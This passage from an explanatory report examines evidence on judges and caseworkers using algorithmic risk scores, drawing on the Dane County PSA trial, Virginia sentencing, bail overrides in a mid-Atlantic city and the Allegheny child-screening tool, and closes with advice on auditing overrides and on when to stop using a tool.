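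The timing may matter too, because a judge who reads a score first may anchor on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, so anything the defendant said at the hearing usually came after the decision. If judges write down their own forecasts before seeing the score, the court will at least have a record of what the score changed, although neither the Wisconsin trial nor the mid-Atlantic study tested this.

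The evidence is better on whether to show a recommendation or only a forecast. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if the defendant offends. The Associated Press (2019) reported a Dane County hearing that fits this explanation. A court commissioner called the case of a man with three pending charges "a close call" and released him without cash bail, saying he would go along with the PSA.

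A recommendation therefore does more than inform the judge. If a county wants more releases, a recommendation may be a good way to get them, but the threshold is then a policy about acceptable risk, and someone should adopt it openly. A court that wants only a forecast should omit the recommendation and show the local rate for the defendant's score next to the rate for all defendants.

The judge also needs to know what the score omits. In the mid-Atlantic city, the report listed facts outside the score, such as homelessness, and an official could recommend against following the tool. Officials did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A form that mainly collects reasons for detention will push judges towards it, so the form should also include facts that make release safer, such as a place in a treatment programme.

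Requiring judges to explain every override makes overrides easier to check, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it. A fairer rule would require a one-sentence explanation in every case, whether or not the judge agrees with the tool. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override the tool for any reason, and the research there does not show whether having to explain overrides would have improved their decisions.

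### The Dane County trial

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

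The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or require cash bail. The table gives the interim results for 1,891 cases, from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
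| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and judges were no more lenient or severe overall.

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment provides a way round it. Let g be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Then:

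needless cash bail = g − share of all defendants who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble

Since g should be about the same in both groups, subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it. In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, 52.4% of defendants in the group without the tool got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. Needless cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower with the tool. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime was also lower, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Chance could easily produce differences this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in error rates for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

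The recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge alone, but how much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For missed hearings, the judge alone was better if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly trusting someone with a signature bond. For violent crime, the judge alone was better even if needless bail was only 0.35 times as bad. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. The local table that turns scores into recommendations may be part of the problem, because a higher threshold for cash bail would have led to less needless bail.

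The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason for caution about replacing a disappointing score with a chatbot that has the same few facts.

The interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which were similar. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of defendants in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and the tool had no significant effect on missed hearings, days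 in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, neither certain. The score separated risky from safe defendants poorly in this county, where people with high and low scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail also seems to have changed few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have achieved little, because bail would have made a difference for so few defendants. A county in this position might benefit more from testing orders other than cash bail than from buying another score.

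### Judges with other aims in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just on either side of the threshold for recommending diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups had nearly the same risk, so the recommendation itself seems to have influenced judges. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

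Low-risk offenders received shorter sentences and high-risk offenders longer ones, so total incarceration stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

The judges' treatment of young people explains part of this. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason to blame offenders less. After Virginia introduced the scores, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase would have been 15 points. The judges may have thought that young people deserved shorter sentences despite the risk, so these lenient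 decisions are not necessarily prediction errors.

Other departures from the scores are harder to defend because they can make treatment less equal. There was no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, but they did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. An earlier version of Albright's paper reports a similar problem in bail, where lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

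Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. This resembles Albright's explanation for bail, although neither study had direct evidence of the judges' motives.

### The judges who improved on the tool

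Bail decisions are better than sentencing decisions for measuring the accuracy of overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, as in New York, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overall, they overrode 18%.

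On average, these overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rate. This increase came from the 90% of judges who did worse than the tool. Nearly 70% of judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random, which suggests that their reasons for overriding the tool made their decisions worse.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants with similar records. They had similar experience and political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts outside the score. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave far more to demographic factors such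 as race.

The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results. The successful judges more often ordered treatment or counselling, so some of their advantage may come from choosing orders that helped, as well as from better forecasts.

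These findings suggest that a court should teach judges which missing facts to look for instead of just telling them to use their discretion. But the hearings in this city usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The results may not hold where judges learn more from the hearing.

### The Allegheny screening tool

Child protection depends more heavily on social judgment. When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether the agency should investigate the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the worker a score that predicts later official events, such as removal to foster care. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong.

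A technical fault once caused the tool to show some workers wrong scores, but they still had the report itself and could notice that a score did not fit. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions and found that they were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, so they were not simply obeying it. It also found that their willingness to follow the recommendation did not differ by race in a way that would have made earlier injustices worse.

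In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers used their discretion to reduce the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated county data. Smaller disparities don't by themselves show that the decisions were more accurate, since the workers could have equalised investigation rates by missing some children in danger or investigating more safe families.

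*Better Together?* (2025) reports a different field experiment, in which access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The score seems to have corrected the workers' judgments, the reverse of what happened in Allegheny. One explanation the researchers consider is that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They also note that the workers were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality, so an agency with different staff might get different results.

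Allegheny County took more care than many buyers do. It commissioned an ethical review before introducing the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The same paper warns that poor families and communities of colour may be at a disadvantage because government databases hold more information about them. The analysis by Stapleton and colleagues dates from April 2022, so it can't show how the tool and its users perform today.

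### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means following advice when the other information in the case should have shown that the advice was wrong. Neglect means ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. The rate of agreement can't reveal either, because a judge who follows the tool in 95% of cases may have checked each one carefully, and one who follows it in 60% may be rejecting the best advice.

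A whole project can be wasted if decision makers ignore its predictions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored them. People can also stop paying attention when they get too many warnings. One hospital tool raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

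A court can test for both problems with closed cases. Suppose staff give twenty judges the same 50 old files and secretly change the score in ten of them so that it plainly conflicts with the record. If judges follow the original scores 80% of the time and the altered ones 78%, they are barely checking. If the rates are 80% and 30%, they notice most of the errors. If both rates are about 50%, the score probably has little influence. Staff should do this only as an exercise, because a false score in a live case could send someone to jail.

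Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make poor tools seem legitimate. People often can't do the checking that the rules require, yet an agency can answer any complaint about the tool by saying that a person made the final decision. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city made matters worse with their corrections, which supports his claim that people often can't do the checking. The Allegheny workers are evidence against that claim because they did notice wrong scores.

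Human oversight can give false reassurance even where it sometimes works. Dane County's commissioners were free to reject the PSA, but that did not make the tool useful. Green is therefore right that an agency should test what a human reviewer catches before counting the reviewer as a safeguard. This is not a reason to remove the reviewer, because people whose cases the tool handles badly would then have even less protection.

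### How to audit overrides

Auditors need a record of the score, the judge's first forecast, the decision, the reason for it and the outcome. Staff should separate cases where the judge overrode the score to release someone from cases where the judge overrode it to detain someone, because the court sees outcomes only for the people it releases.

Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each receive 400 defendants with high scores. A released defendant "failed" if they missed a hearing or were arrested again.

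| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| High-score defendants | 400 | 400 |
| Released | 100 | 300 |
| Released and failed | 25 | 105 |
| Failure rate among those released | 25% | 35% |

If both judges had picked at random whom to release, they should have had about the same failure rate. If Judge B would also have released everyone Judge A released, then B's additional 200 releases led to 80 additional failures, a rate of 40%. Judge A seems to have picked safer people from a group that the tool rates alike. This suggests that Judge A had useful private information, such as who had a place in treatment.

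It does not prove it, for several reasons:

- The difference may be luck. A standard formula puts the true gap anywhere from about 0 to 20 percentage points.
- Judge A may have released the people with the lowest scores within the high group. She would then be using information that the tool already has.
- Judge A may have ordered more treatment or supervision, which prevented failures among people who were no safer to begin with.
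- Judge B may not have released everyone whom Judge A would have released, in which case the 40% figure is wrong.

The figures also don't show that A is the better judge. A judge who releases only a quarter of defendants can choose the safest, so she should have a lower failure rate. A fair test compares her failure rate with the one the tool would achieve at the same release rate. Judge A did worse than the tool if the 100 defendants with the lowest detailed scores would have had a failure rate of 20%, and better if their rate would have been 32%.

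Staff can't calculate that rate directly from the files, because some of those defendants were in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges. For everyone below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people released. They extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. In the example, the failure rate rises from 25% to 35% as the release rate rises from 25% to 75%, so a straight line reaches 40% at full release. Two judges are far too few for a reliable line. Even with 62 judges, assuming the best or worst about every detained defendant, instead of extending a line, would have put the share of judges who performed worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%.

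Estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. Judges averaged about 610 cases each, and so about 110 overrides. A court should be slow to discipline or reward a judge on such figures. It can learn more by grouping the whole court's overrides by reason. Overrides for a confirmed hospital stay, which resemble the broken-leg case, may turn out well, but those based on "attitude" may not. If overrides for a particular reason keep improving decisions, the developers can try adding the fact behind it to the score.

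In sentencing and child protection, the auditor must also ask whether the override was a forecast or a value judgment. A judge who writes "high risk, but he is 19 and a shorter sentence is deserved" has made a value judgment, which later events can't refute. An appeal court can review that reason, and the auditor can check whether the judge applies it to every 19-year-old.

### When to stop

A court should choose its stopping rules before it starts, because staff who have invested in a tool will find reasons to keep it. Dane County ended random assignment in December 2019 and supplied the score in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020, as announced in Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final results arrived four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool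 used in release decisions. The trial found no harm, so keeping the PSA wasn't reckless, but a tool with no measurable benefit still takes staff time and may give its users unjustified confidence.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The software produces wrong scores | Switch it off at once and recalculate every affected score |
| People with high scores fail hardly more often than people with low scores | Stop using the score to justify detention or supervision |
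| Stated percentages no longer match local outcomes | Suspend the percentages until someone has corrected and retested them |
| Judges follow altered scores in exercises as often as true ones | Withdraw the score until judges can show that they notice errors |
| Judges treat people with the same score increasingly differently by ethnicity | Pause and examine the overrides behind the gap |
| A large enough trial finds no benefit | End use unless the tool saves money or time without doing harm |
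| Nobody can obtain the outcomes | Stop, because the court can't tell whether the score predicts well or does any good |

Where it can, the court should set a numerical threshold for each warning sign, such as the smallest acceptable difference in missed hearings between high and low scores. A named person outside the team that runs the tool should have the power to suspend it without the vendor's agreement. That person should also make sure judges have a working procedure for deciding without the score, because otherwise the court may feel unable to switch the tool off.

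Decisions the court has already made remain in effect after it stops using the predictions. If a fault raised some defendants' scores in March and staff discover it in June, some of those defendants may still be in jail because of it. The court should find the affected cases, tell the defendants and their lawyers, and offer new hearings quickly, starting with anyone still detained.
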